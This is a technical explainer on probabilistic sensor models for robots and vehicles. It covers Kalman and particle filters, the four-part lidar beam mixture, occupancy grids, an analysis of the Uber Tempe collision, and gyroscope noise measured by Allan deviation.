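# Probabilistic sensor models: connecting sensor data to the state of a world model

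## What a sensor model is and how it differs from a classifier

A probabilistic sensor model gives the probability of each reading a sensor could return, for every possible state of the world. Engineers combine the model with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to estimate where things are and how fast they are moving from a stream of imperfect readings. Aircraft, spacecraft and mobile robots have navigated this way for decades. The best-known form of the calculation, the Kalman filter, comes from a 1960 paper by Rudolf Kalman.

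Many newer machines, including self-driving cars, use a learned classifier for part of the work of interpreting sensor data. A neural network takes in a camera image or a laser scan and returns a label such as "pedestrian", usually with a score, and the rest of the software acts on the label. Sensor models and classifiers are both used to draw conclusions about the world from data, but they rest on different assumptions, and a sensor model's assumptions are much easier to test separately from the machine that uses it.

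### From a reading to a state

The state, x, is the set of quantities in the world that the task depends on, such as a position, a speed, or whether an obstacle is present. Bestmann, Görner and Zhang (2018) explain in *Intelligent Robotics*, a University of Hamburg lecture course, that nobody can measure state variables directly, so software has to estimate them from noisy data. For example, a laser range finder times a pulse of light to a wall and back and returns a number, the reading z. This reading seldom exactly matches the state, which is the actual distance to the wall.

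A world model describes how the state changes and how actions affect it. For example, a robot that drives one metre towards a wall ends up about one metre nearer, with some error from wheel slip. The sensor model, also called the likelihood, is p(z|x), the probability of reading z given state x. The simplest sensor model for a range finder is a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on the true distance. With a standard deviation of 0.2 m, a wall at 9.4 m produces a reading between 9.0 and 9.8 m about 95% of the time.

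For a fixed state, the probabilities of all possible readings add up to one. For a fixed reading, the same numbers compared across states need not add up to anything in particular, because they are not yet probabilities of states. To get those, Bayes' rule needs one more ingredient:

p(x|z) = p(z|x) · p(x) / p(z)

Here p(x) is the prior, the probability of the state before the reading, and p(x|z) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. The denominator p(z) is the total probability of the reading over all states, and it only rescales the result so that the posterior sums to one.

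### Predict, correct, repeat

In a changing world the software has to do this repeatedly, and a Bayesian filter is the procedure for it. Gupta (2024), in the University of Washington course *Autonomous Robotics*, divides the filter into two steps. The prediction step applies the dynamics to the current belief, given the action taken, and usually makes the belief vaguer. The correction step applies Bayes' rule to the new reading and usually makes the belief sharper. Each posterior, once projected forward in time, becomes the next prior, so the filter never has to store old readings. This depends on the Markov assumption that the present state holds everything in the past that matters for the future.

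The Kalman filter is the case in which everything is linear and Gaussian. For a single quantity the belief is then just a mean m and a variance P, the square of the standard deviation. With an action u, fixed coefficients a and b, and a variance Q for the disturbances that the world model leaves out, the prediction is

m⁻ = a·m + b·u,  P⁻ = a²·P + Q

where the raised minus marks a value from before the reading. With a reading z, a factor h that converts the state into the sensor's units, and a sensor noise variance R, the correction is

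v = z − h·m⁻,  S = h²·P⁻ + R,  K = h·P⁻ / S

m = m⁻ + K·v,  P = P⁻ − K²·S

The innovation, v, is the difference between the actual reading and the reading the filter predicted. (*Implementation of Kalman Filter with Python Language* (2012), which gives these equations in matrix form, also uses the name "measurement residual".) S is the variance the filter predicts for the innovation. The gain, K, sets how far the estimate moves towards the reading.

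Suppose a robot's filter predicts that a wall is 10.0 m away, with a standard deviation of 1.0 m. Its range finder, which has a standard deviation of 0.2 m, returns 9.4 m. The sensor measures distance directly, so h = 1. The variances are P⁻ = 1.00 for the prediction and R = 0.04 for the sensor.

- The innovation is 9.4 − 10.0 = −0.6 m. Its expected variance is 1.00 + 0.04 = 1.04, a standard deviation of 1.02 m, so a reading 0.6 m short is nothing unusual.
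- The gain is 1.00 / 1.04 = 0.96.
- The posterior mean is 10.0 − 0.96 × 0.6 = 9.42 m.
- With h = 1 the variance formula reduces to (1 − K)·P⁻, which comes to 0.04 / 1.04 = 0.0385, a standard deviation of 0.196 m.

The new estimate is close to the reading because the reading's variance is 25 times smaller than the prediction's. *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering* (2017) gives the general rule that each estimate should be weighted in inverse proportion to its variance. If the filter had predicted 10.0 m with a standard deviation of 0.05 m, the same reading would have moved the estimate by less than 4 cm. If the robot then drives one metre forward and wheel slip adds a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the next prediction is 8.42 m with a standard deviation of 0.22 m, and the gain for the next reading falls to about 0.55.

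*Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) shows that the filter's Gaussian equals the true posterior when the linear and Gaussian assumptions hold. It also notes that the variance update does not depend on the data. If the range finder had returned 4.0 m instead of 9.4 m, the filter would put the wall at 4.23 m, and its standard deviation would still be 0.196 m. The innovation would be −6 m, nearly six times its expected standard deviation. The filter assumes its model is correct, so detecting such a discrepancy takes a separate test on the innovations, which the equations above do not include.

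### The classifier's hidden prior

A classifier directly estimates p(x|z), such as the probability that there is a pedestrian given this image. Roboticists call a direct rule from reading to state an inverse sensor model. Occupancy grids, maps that hold the probability that each square contains something, commonly use one. In *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020) object to reasoning from the reading back to the world, because the world causes the reading and many different arrangements of the world could cause the same one. Bayes' rule also produces a probability of the state, but it uses a causal model of the sensor and a prior that anyone can inspect, whereas the training data determine a classifier's prior.

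The probability that a pedestrian is present depends on how common pedestrians are, as well as on the sensor data. Suppose a pattern appears in 50% of scenes that contain a pedestrian and in 1% of scenes that do not. The likelihood ratio is then 50, meaning the pattern is 50 times as probable with a pedestrian as without. Bayes' rule gives posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds. If 10% of scenes contain a pedestrian, the prior odds are 1 to 9, the posterior odds are 50 to 9, and the probability is 85%. If only 0.1% do, the prior odds are 1 to 999 and the probability is 5%. Counting gives the same 5%, because out of 100,000 scenes, 100 contain a pedestrian and 50 of those show the pattern, while 999 of the 99,900 scenes without a pedestrian also show it.

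A classifier trained on data in which one scene in ten contains a pedestrian learns to return 85% for this pattern, which is correct for that data. On the emptier road it still returns 85%, although the correct figure is 5%. The camera and the appearance of pedestrians are the same on both roads, so the likelihood ratio is still 50, and a filter with an explicit sensor model needs only a new prior.

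Someone who knows the training base rate can correct the classifier's output for a different road by dividing the base rate out of the classifier's odds, which recovers the ratio of 50, and multiplying by the local prior odds. This works if the classifier's scores were accurate probabilities on the training data and if pedestrians look much the same in both places, and neither condition is safe to assume. Engineers can instead treat the label itself as a sensor reading. They count how often the network returns "bicycle" when the object is a person pushing one, for example, and the resulting table is a sensor model, with the network as part of the sensor. A filter can then combine the labels over time, treating each as evidence of known strength. On the emptier road, a second, independent reading with a ratio of 50 would raise the probability from 5% to 71%, but successive video frames are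 far from independent, so real gains are smaller.

### The Tempe collision

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data, and the times and labels below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

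| Seconds before impact | Label | Path the software predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | stationary or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
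| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The right-hand column keeps changing because the software was designed to stop using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever its label changed, and to treat anything labelled "other" as stationary. So although the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and kept detecting her, it recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

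Her positions alone would have been evidence that she was moving. If we assume, for illustration, independent position errors with the 0.2 m standard deviation of the range finder above, two position fixes one second apart give a speed with a standard deviation of 0.28 m/s. A walking pace of about 1.4 m/s is then about five standard deviations from standing still, however the classifier labels her. A filter whose state includes position and velocity keeps that information when the label changes. Jha and colleagues interpret the accident in much the same way. They argue that the tracker's model of the world was too poor and was updated without regard to its prior state. They propose using the model to predict the sensor readings, which they compare to a Kalman filter. Their paper is, as they say, purely conceptual, so it argues for a design without showing that it would have prevented this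 death.

The Tempe collision shows only that a system can discard good evidence if it lets an unstable label decide whether to keep its measurements. The fault lay in the rule that connected the classifier to the tracker. Changes in an object's label do much less harm if the tracker keeps the object's history, and Uber changed its software to do this after the crash.

NTSB gave two other reasons for the failed path prediction. The software never identified the woman as a pedestrian, and it could not assign anyone the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. The second defect is in the world model, so a perfect sensor model would not have fixed it. If the prior probability of a crossing is zero, Bayes' rule gives a posterior probability of zero whatever the sensor data. The table shows a possible sign of this at 3.9 seconds, when the label had held long enough for some history to count and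 the software still predicted that she would move along the lane with the traffic. Uber later reported a simulation in which newer software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, but that version included both the retained history and the crossing goal, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator in the driver's seat, whose phone had distracted her throughout the trip, rather than the software. It listed Uber's weak safety procedures among the contributing factors. The software also held back braking for one second after it recognised the emergency, and Uber had switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking. These findings concern one developmental system in 2018. The investigators did not measure how often classifiers in general go wrong, and they had no car with an explicit sensor model for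 comparison.

### What can be checked, and against what

A sensor model might claim that, at 10 m from a flat wall, a sensor's readings average 10 m with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. Anyone can test this without a robot by measuring the distance to a wall with a more accurate instrument and comparing it with a few thousand of the sensor's readings. The test can show that the claim is false, and its result applies to any machine that uses the sensor under those conditions. A classifier's requirement to "detect every pedestrian" can't be tested this way, because it doesn't specify whether to count a person on a scooter, a face on a poster, or someone with only a shoe visible behind a van. People can label examples and count disagreements, but then the labels are the only definition of a pedestrian, and they don't cover unusual cases. An explicit sensor model has the same problem if its state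 variable is "a pedestrian is present", but the problem is smaller if the state consists of positions, sizes and speeds.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers can formalise safety for a self-driving car as a whole, even where nobody can formalise what it means for its object detector to be correct. For example, the definition of safety could be a rule about the distance between the car and other solid objects.

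Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for building AI systems. Each proposal has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it doesn't, in both cases relative to the world model.

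A guarantee "relative to the world model" has to account for sensors. The specification concerns states, such as the gap between car and pedestrian, but the AI system receives only sensor readings and chooses its actions based on them. To bound the probability that the gap closes, the verifier must therefore know which readings the system is likely to get in each state. The formal definition that Dalrymple and colleagues give in an appendix includes this information. For each state and action, their world model returns probability distributions over the next state and the next observation together, and the part that covers the observation is a sensor model, though they don't call it one. They acknowledge that critics may think the world too complex to model accurately enough, and part of their answer is that a model should include its own uncertainty. The definition therefore allows a set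 of distributions instead of a single one. A developer who cannot tell whether a range finder's standard deviation is 0.2 m or 0.3 m could include a distribution for each value and require the guarantee to hold for both.

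## Writing down the likelihood of a range sensor

The wall example above gave the range finder a single bell curve centred on the true distance. Real range finders also return readings that this curve cannot account for. For example, a person may step between the robot and the wall, a black surface may absorb the laser pulse, or a sonar ping may glance off a smooth wall and never come back. The likelihood must give each of these events some probability, because a reading with probability zero under the true state permanently rules that state out.

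The reading also depends on the surroundings. For a robot indoors, the state x is usually its pose (position and heading), and a map m records where the walls and other fixed objects are. The sensor model then becomes p(z|x,m). *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that the range a lidar (laser) beam returns depends on where the beam first meets an obstacle in the map.

### Four causes for one reading

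The usual model for a single beam is a mixture, a weighted sum of simpler distributions that each represent one cause of a reading. De Laet, De Schutter and Bruyninckx (2014), in *A Rigorously Bayesian Beam Model and an Adaptive Full Scan Model*, trace an early version to Fox and colleagues. It covered two causes, an object on the map and an object missing from it. Thrun, Burgard and Fox (2005) added sensor failures and unexplained readings, and their version became the standard.

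The calculation starts with ray casting. The software places the sensor on the map at pose x and follows the beam in a straight line until it reaches an occupied point. The length of that line is the expected distance, z*. The four components are then:

- Hit, a Gaussian around the expected distance: p_hit(z) = exp(−(z − z*)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π)).
- Short, an exponential for objects that the map lacks: p_short(z) = λ·exp(−λz) / (1 − exp(−λz*)) for z between 0 and z*, and zero beyond. The curve falls with distance because near objects hide the ones behind them, so the sensor reports a person at 5 m only if nobody is standing closer.
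- Max, a spike for missing echoes: all the probability sits on the single value z_max, the sensor's maximum range.
- Random, a uniform remainder: p_rand(z) = 1/z_max for every z below the maximum.

The likelihood of a reading adds them up, with weights that sum to one:

p(z|x,m) = w_hit·p_hit + w_short·p_short + w_max·p_max + w_rand·p_rand

Suppose the expected distance is 10 m, σ is 5 cm, the maximum range is 30 m, λ is 0.2 per metre, and the weights are 0.85, 0.08, 0.02 and 0.05, in the order above. The table gives each component's contribution to the density, in probability per metre, for three possible readings.

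| Component | Reading of 7 m | Reading of 10 m | Reading of 13 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | practically 0 | 6.782 | practically 0 |
| Short | 0.0046 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Max | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 0.0017 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |
| Total | 0.0062 | 6.786 | 0.0017 |

A density can exceed one because it becomes a probability only when multiplied by a width. The chance of a reading within a one-centimetre interval around 10 m is about 6.8%. The spike adds nothing to the values in the table because it applies only at 30 m, where it gives a 2% chance of a missing echo.

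A 10 m reading is about 1,100 times as probable as a 7 m one, but a 7 m reading still leaves the robot's true position possible. With the Gaussian alone, a 7 m reading would lie 60 standard deviations from the expected distance and have a density of about 10⁻⁷⁸¹. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds this to zero, so one passer-by would be enough to eliminate the true position. A reading 3 m too short is nearly four times as probable as one 3 m too long, because people and furniture can shorten a beam's path, while only the random term in the model accounts for a reading that much too long.

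### Fitting the weights

An engineer can set the parameters by hand, adjusting them until the curve looks like a histogram of real readings. A more systematic method is to record readings from known poses and search for the parameters that make those readings most probable. This search is difficult because the cause of each reading is unknown. The expectation-maximisation algorithm (EM) handles this by alternating two steps.

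In the expectation step, the algorithm uses the current parameters to divide each reading among the causes in proportion to their contributions. The 7 m reading above counts as 73% unexpected object and 27% random. In the maximisation step, each weight becomes that cause's average share over all the readings. The new σ is the root-mean-square error of the readings, weighted by their hit shares, and the new λ is the inverse of the average reading, weighted by the short shares. The two steps repeat until the parameters stop changing. The rule for λ is approximate because it ignores the cut-off at z*. It gives about 0.29 instead of 0.2 for short readings drawn from the example's own curve. The method needs poses more accurate than the sensor, and measuring those is a separate problem.

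De Laet and colleagues also use EM, but they object to the exponential. It follows from assuming that a beam has the same chance of meeting an unmapped object in every metre of its path, which puts no limit on how many such objects there are. They assume that n unmapped objects lie along the beam with probability (1 − p)·pⁿ, so that a few are more likely than many, and that each is equally likely to be anywhere up to the maximum range. An object blocks the wall only if it is nearer than the wall, which has probability u = z*/z_max. Summing over all n, the probability that something blocks the wall is

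p′ = u·p / (1 − (1 − u)·p)

This weight grows with the distance to the wall, whereas the standard model uses one weight for every distance. To reproduce the example's short weight of 0.08 at 10 m, p has to be 0.22. The weight then drops to 0.017 for a wall at 2 m and rises to 0.18 for a wall at 25 m. A fixed weight therefore overstates how often the sensor detects a distant wall. The change of curve matters less, raising the density of the 7 m reading from 0.006 to 0.009 per metre. The revised model has four free parameters instead of five, and De Laet and colleagues report that it represents their experimental data as well as the standard model does.

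### Finding a robot on a map

A Kalman filter cannot use this mixture directly, because the mixture is not Gaussian. Robots often use a particle filter instead, which represents the belief by thousands of guessed poses, called particles. If the robot's starting pose is unknown, the software scatters the particles over the whole map. When the robot drives, the software moves every particle by the same command plus a random amount of wheel slip. When a reading arrives, the software casts a ray from each particle and weights the particle by the likelihood of the reading at that pose.

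Take four particles and a reading of 10.0 m, with the parameters above.

| Expected distance from the particle | Likelihood of the reading (per metre) | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10.0 m | 6.79 | 88.0% |
| 10.1 m | 0.92 | 12.0% |
| 13.0 m | 0.0040 | 0.05% |
| 7.0 m | 0.0017 | 0.02% |

The particle that expects 13 m keeps more than twice the weight of the one that expects 7 m, because somebody might be standing in front of a wall 13 m away. The filter then draws new particles from the old ones, with probabilities equal to their weights, so poses that fit the data multiply and the others mostly disappear. In a building with several similar corridors, a cluster of particles usually survives in each corridor until the robot turns a corner or passes something distinctive.

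The software multiplies the likelihoods of the beams in a scan, which treats the beams as independent given the pose and the map. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* notes that this assumption is not exact, because neighbouring beams may hit the same object, but that the method works well in many practical settings.

Very accurate sensors cause a different problem. With σ at 5 cm, a particle whose expected distance is wrong by only 20 cm gets a likelihood of 0.0064, about a thousandth of the best value and little more than a particle 3 m off. If no particle lies close to the true pose, the filter can hardly distinguish particles that are nearly right from those that are far off. Engineers therefore widen σ. De Laet and colleagues describe a version by Pfaff and colleagues that keeps the likelihood smooth while the robot searches the whole map and sharpens it once the robot is only tracking its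 position.

*ShelfAware* (2025), a localization system for low-cost sensors, takes this widening far. It builds a flat laser-like scan from the central band of a depth camera's image and scores each beam with the four-part mixture, using a maximum range of 6 m and a σ of 2.0. If σ is in metres like the range, the Gaussian peaks at 0.20 per metre against 0.17 for the uniform component, so a perfect reading adds very little to a particle's weight. The short component, as published, also lacks the normalising factor, so at λ = 0.1 it integrates to at most 0.45 instead of 1. A likelihood tuned like this can still rank poses well enough to find the robot, but it should not be used as an estimate of the sensor's error rate.

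Even a well-fitted mixture fails in crowds. De Laet and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Fox and colleagues that the mixture describes blockage only on average, so it copes with occasional interruptions but becomes inadequate when more than half of the readings are corrupted. One remedy is to compute the probability that an unmapped object caused each reading, as in the expectation step above, and discard the readings with a high probability. Another is to add the people to the state and estimate their positions too, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of independent variables.

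### Skipping the ray

Ray casting is expensive. With 1,000 particles and 360 beams, each scan needs 360,000 rays. The likelihood also jumps when a small turn makes a beam miss a chair leg and hit the wall behind it. The likelihood field avoids both problems. It takes the endpoint of the beam, the spot where the reading would place an obstacle if the particle's pose were right, and looks up the distance d from that spot to the nearest obstacle on the map:

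q = w_hit·exp(−d² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) + w_rand / z_max

The software can compute d for every spot on the map in advance, so scoring a beam takes one table lookup. The score also changes smoothly as the pose changes.

Unlike ray casting, the likelihood field doesn't describe how a sensor works. It ignores everything between the sensor and the endpoint, so beams can pass through walls. For the particle with an expected range of 7 m, if the next room has a wall exactly 10 m along the same line, ray casting gives a 10 m reading a density of 0.0017, while the likelihood field gives it 6.8, about 4,000 times as much. The likelihood field also isn't a probability distribution over readings, because it doesn't always integrate to 1. For a beam whose line crosses thin walls at 7 m and 10 m, the Gaussian parts alone integrate to 1.7. The likelihood field has no component for unexpected objects, and it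 usually discards missing echoes, even though they are evidence of open space.

Several recent systems score endpoints in related ways. *Robust Localization for Autonomous Vehicles in Highway Scenes* (2026) describes a system with two maps. One is made of 0.8 m cubes, each storing the mean and covariance of the lidar points that fell inside it. The other is a flat grid of 12.5 cm cells, each storing the mean and variance of the brightness of the returns, which adds information that geometry alone lacks. The software samples poses around a Kalman filter's prediction, computes each one's likelihood from both maps, and gives the filter the best pose as a measurement with its own covariance. If the filter's prediction is off by more than the search range, the true pose is not among the candidates.

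*NM-LIO* (2026) estimates a vehicle's motion from the scans of several lidars mounted on it. It assumes that each measured point lies on a small plane fitted to nearby points in the local map. The error is the distance from the point to that plane, which should be zero, and its uncertainty is computed from the raw noise of the lidar that measured the point. Points from a precise lidar therefore affect the estimate more than points from a noisy one. This refines the Gaussian component of the mixture but does not account for points that come from a passing car.

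Radar returns are more scattered than lidar returns, so an endpoint can miss the obstacle that produced it. *RICH-SLAM* (2026), a radar system that builds a map while locating the vehicle on it, checks the map at the endpoint and at neighbouring points within a set radius, and uses the highest occupancy it finds. When it adds readings to the map, it samples several points along each beam, where an earlier model sampled one, so it uses more of the beam's path than the endpoint alone. A drawback of searching within a radius is that every pose that puts the endpoint near an obstacle gets the same score.

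### Turning readings into a map

Everything so far assumed a map. To build one from known poses, most robots reverse the direction of inference and fill in the cells of an occupancy grid. *Mapping*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, credits the idea to Hans Moravec and Alberto Elfes in 1985. In *Learning Sensor Models for Evidence Grids*, Moravec and Blackwell (1991) describe the aim as accumulating small amounts of information from individual readings into an increasingly accurate and confident map. Their first experiments used a ring of 24 sonar sensors on a mobile robot.

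A grid of 10,000 cells has 2¹⁰·⁰⁰⁰ possible maps, far too many to give each a probability, so the method estimates every cell separately, using an inverse sensor model. For a reading of 3 m, the model might give cells about 3 m away a 0.7 probability of being occupied, cells nearer than that 0.3, and cells beyond it 0.5, which means no information. The software stores the logarithm of the odds, l = log(p / (1 − p)), and updates it by addition:

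l_new = l_old + log(p(occupied|z) / (1 − p(occupied|z))) − l₀

Here l₀ is the log-odds of the prior, which is zero for a prior of 0.5. A value of 0.7 adds 0.85. Three such hits add up to 2.54, which converts back to a probability of 0.93.

The l₀ term is there because the inverse model has a prior built into it, like the pedestrian classifier's base rate. Suppose the 0.7 is based on a prior that half of all cells are occupied, but only one in ten is occupied in the real building. Each hit multiplies the odds by 7/3, so three hits multiply them by 12.7. If the odds start at 1 to 9, three hits raise the probability of occupancy to 59%, compared with 93% if they start even. A developer can derive an inverse model from a forward one by drawing random maps and poses, simulating readings and fitting a function from reading to occupancy. The share of occupied cells in the random maps then becomes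 the prior, even if the developer didn't intend it.

*Millimeter Wave Radar* (2026) presents an inverse model whose obstacle probability is questionable. The method combines radar echoes from a moving sensor into a map of signal amplitudes, then converts each cell's amplitude into an obstacle probability with the cumulative curve of the Rayleigh distribution, which describes the amplitude of pure noise. The noise scale comes from the radar's thermal noise. For an amplitude of twice that scale, the curve gives 0.86, which is the probability that noise alone would stay below that amplitude, not the probability that an obstacle is present. If one cell in a hundred holds an obstacle, then at most 7% of the cells with amplitudes that high hold one, because noise produces such amplitudes in about 14% of the empty cells. The curve can still separate strong echoes from weak ones, and repeated readings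 help, but it uses neither a prior nor a model of an obstacle's echo.

### Wide cones and conflicting cells

Estimating cells separately works well for narrow laser beams but badly for sonar. A sonar pulse spreads out in a cone, so an echo from 3 m means that something lies somewhere on an arc 3 m away. For a 15° cone, the arc is about 80 cm long and covers eight 10 cm cells. The inverse model above gives each of the eight a 0.7 probability of being occupied, which implies five or six occupied cells on average, although a single door frame could explain the echo.

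Now suppose a neighbouring cone overlaps four of those cells and returns 5 m because it passes through the open doorway beside the frame. The model gives the four cells 0.3, so the two updates cancel and the cells end at 0.5. But if both readings are correct, those four cells must be empty and the obstacle must be in one of the other four. The grid also depends on how often each sensor fires. Two more echoes from the frame would raise the empty cells to 0.84, and the map would show the doorway as blocked.

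A forward model removes the conflict by scoring whole maps. *Improved Occupancy Grid Learning* (Collins, Collins and Ryan, 2007) classifies the 1985 method as an inverse model and a 2001 method by Thrun as a forward one. The forward approach looks for the map that makes all the readings together most probable, taking into account how common occupied cells are. One way is to start from an empty map, change one cell at a time, and keep each change that improves the map's score.

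With the mixture from the worked example and a prior of one occupied cell in ten, marking one of the four remaining cells as occupied raises the density of the 3 m reading from 0.010 to 6.8, a factor of 650, and lowers the prior by a factor of 9. Marking a second cell lowers the prior by another factor of 9 without raising the density, since one obstacle already explains the echo. If a cell in the doorway were marked, only the uniform component would account for the 5 m reading, so the search rejects that option. The resulting map has one occupied cell and an open door, with no contradiction.

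However, the search picks arbitrarily among the four cells, and it returns one map with no estimate of how uncertain each cell is. It can also stop at a map that no single change improves, even though a better one exists. It has to store the readings and revisit them, whereas a log-odds grid can discard each reading after adding it. Collins and colleagues call this choice between on-line and offline operation "the robotic mapping dilemma".

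### What the four causes leave out

The mixture assumes that each beam meets one surface, which returns one echo. Rife and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Lidar Range-Measurement Ambiguity due to Multiple Returns*, tested that assumption by compiling the ranges that single beams returned over time while the lidar was still or nearly still. They used two existing datasets, taking 30 successive frames from a courtyard at the University of Oxford and 50 from a car park in Virginia.

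Ranges to solid surfaces matched the Gaussian component, with standard deviations of 2 cm for a flat wall, 1.3 cm for a dense hedge and 0.8 cm for a reflective sign. Ranges to leaves did not match it. They spread over about a metre along a beam through a tree in the courtyard, and the returns from one tree in the car park lay up to 2 m apart. A lidar beam is a narrow cone, so part of it can hit a leaf and part a branch further back, and the sensor may report the range to either.

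The mixture fit worse when the sensor was aimed at a window. Of the 30 readings, about three seem to have come from the glass, some 11.2 m away, and the other 27 from inside the room behind it. On a map that shows the window as part of the wall, the mixture with the example's weights would put roughly 3% of readings beyond the glass, but 90% of these readings were there. A map without the glass fits them much better, but a robot that plans its path on that map may drive into the window.

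An inside corner gave a cluster of ranges with a tail about 10 cm too long. Rife and Li suggest that the beam's direction varied slightly, or that the light bounced from one wall to the other before returning, an effect called multipath that makes an echo arrive late. They say the data cannot distinguish the two explanations. Multipath affects sonar far more. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Learning Grid Sensor Models*, occupancy grids built from sonar worked well in cluttered, rough-walled rooms but failed dramatically in smooth-walled ones, where sound often bounced repeatedly. In 1990 the researchers responded by training the evidence pattern for each sonar range until the combined readings matched a hand-made map of a test area.

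When a beam straddles an edge, some sensors blend the two echoes and report a distance in between, where there is nothing. Engineers call this a mixed pixel. Rain and fog reflect some of the light from close range and weaken the rest, so they produce both extra short readings and extra missing echoes. Short and max weights fitted on a dry day will be too low in rain or fog.

The likelihood also depends on the sensor's settings. Rife and Li note that some lidars let the user choose between the strongest echo and the last one. Road vehicles generally use the strongest, while aircraft mapping terrain can use the last to detect the ground through sparse trees. A likelihood fitted to strongest-echo readings does not describe the same lidar when it is set to report the last echo.

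These effects depend on properties that most maps do not record, such as what a surface is made of and whether it is wet. De Laet and colleagues say that highly accurate models would include surface curvature and absorption, but that these are hard to estimate reliably in unstructured environments, so the literature relies on geometry alone. The random component can account for some of the resulting errors on average, but it treats them as unrelated, even though the window in Oxford returned the "wrong" range nine times out of ten.

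Rife and Li analysed data from ten beam directions, which show that such distributions occur but not how common they are on a road. The spread of ranges among neighbouring beams in one frame resembled the spread along a single beam over time, so a moving vehicle might recognise a window or a tree from a single scan and give readings from it less weight.

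## Measuring sensor noise separately from the system that uses it

The likelihoods above contain numbers, such as a standard deviation of 5 cm or a 2% chance of a missing echo. An engineer can measure these numbers by testing the sensor by itself. An engineer can also adjust them until the whole system performs well, but the adjusted numbers can then compensate for a mistake in the world model, and they may be wrong for any other machine.

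### What an independent test needs

The engineer needs a reference that is clearly more accurate than the sensor. If their errors are unrelated, the standard deviation of the differences between their readings is the square root of the sum of the two variances. A reference with a quarter of the sensor's standard deviation makes the sensor look 3% noisier than it is, and a reference as noisy as the sensor makes it look 41% noisier. A constant error in the reference does more harm, because all of it goes into the sensor's measured bias (its average error) and taking more readings doesn't reduce it.

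The test also can't use the filter's own estimate as the truth. In the first worked example, a range finder with a standard deviation of 20 cm corrected a vague prediction, and the estimate ended up 2 cm from the reading. Over many such corrections, the gaps between reading and estimate would have a standard deviation of about 4 cm, a fifth of the sensor's real noise. If the sensor always read half a metre too long, the estimate would be nearly half a metre too long, and the average gap would be only 2 cm.

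Test conditions have to match the conditions of use. This is usually the hardest requirement to meet, because the sensor's errors depend on things the engineer may not have thought to vary.

### A gyroscope at rest

A gyroscope measures the rate of rotation, and a navigation system adds up its readings to keep track of heading. The true rate needed to measure the gyroscope's noise is easy to find, because a gyroscope fixed to a solid bench rotates only with the Earth, at a constant 15° an hour.

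*Noise-resilient nanophotonic gyroscope with sub-prad phase resolution* (2026) describes the standard analysis for an optical gyroscope. The researchers recorded it at rest for two hours, which gave 72 million readings. They cut the record into blocks of length τ, averaged the readings in each block, and compared each average with the next. The result is the Allan deviation:

σ(τ) = √[ Σ (Ω̄ᵢ₊₁ − Ω̄ᵢ)² / 2(M − 1) ]

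Here Ω̄ᵢ is the average rate in block i and M is the number of blocks. The calculation is repeated for many values of τ and plotted on logarithmic axes. *The TUM VI Benchmark for Evaluating Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2018) derives the slopes that two kinds of noise produce. If each reading has independent noise, averaging over longer blocks reduces it, and the curve falls with a slope of −1/2. If the gyroscope's bias wanders at random, it drifts further over longer blocks, and the curve rises with a slope of +1/2.

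*Analytic Method for Estimating Aircraft Fix Displacement from Gyroscope's Allan-Deviation Parameters* (2022) has an example with noise of 0.03°/h at one second and a drift coefficient of 0.03°/h per square root of an hour. For an averaging time τ, the noise contributes 0.03/√τ to the Allan deviation, with τ in seconds, and the drift contributes 0.03·√(τ/3), with τ in hours. The total Allan deviation is the square root of the sum of their squares.

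| Averaging time | Noise (°/h) | Drift (°/h) | Allan deviation (°/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.0300 | 0.0003 | 0.0300 |
| 10 s | 0.0095 | 0.0009 | 0.0095 |
| 100 s | 0.0030 | 0.0029 | 0.0042 |
| 1,000 s | 0.0009 | 0.0091 | 0.0092 |

The value at one second gives the reading noise. Converted to hours, it is 0.0005° per square root of an hour, so after an hour of adding up readings, noise alone produces a heading error with a standard deviation of 0.0005°. Engineers usually report the lowest point of the curve, about 0.004°/h near 100 seconds, as the bias instability. Averaging for longer makes the estimate worse. For the gyroscope in *Towards Learning-Based Gyrocompassing* (2023), the lowest point came at about 250 seconds.

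A filter uses both numbers. The reading noise sets R, the sensor's variance. To account for the drift, the filter adds the current bias to its state and increases the variance of that bias a little at every prediction.

The Allan variance curve is poorly determined at long averaging times τ, because at a τ of one hour a two-hour record has only two blocks and one difference between them. *Using Inertial Sensors for Position and Orientation Estimation* (2017) adds that the Allan variance describes a stationary sensor and that a constant bias doesn't affect it, so a gyroscope that always reads 10°/h too high has the same curve as one without that bias. In a dataset described in the same tutorial, the bias on one axis changed by about 0.0003 radians per second between the first and last minute. A filter still using the first minute's bias at the end would gain about 1° of heading error every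 minute. Measuring how the bias behaves under heat or vibration requires recording the gyroscope under those conditions.

### Photons and grey levels

For a camera, physics supplies much of the reference. Photons arrive at random, so the number of electrons a pixel collects varies between exposures, with a variance equal to the mean. The photon transfer method uses this relation to measure a camera's noise, and the European Machine Vision Association's EMVA 1288 standard builds on that method.

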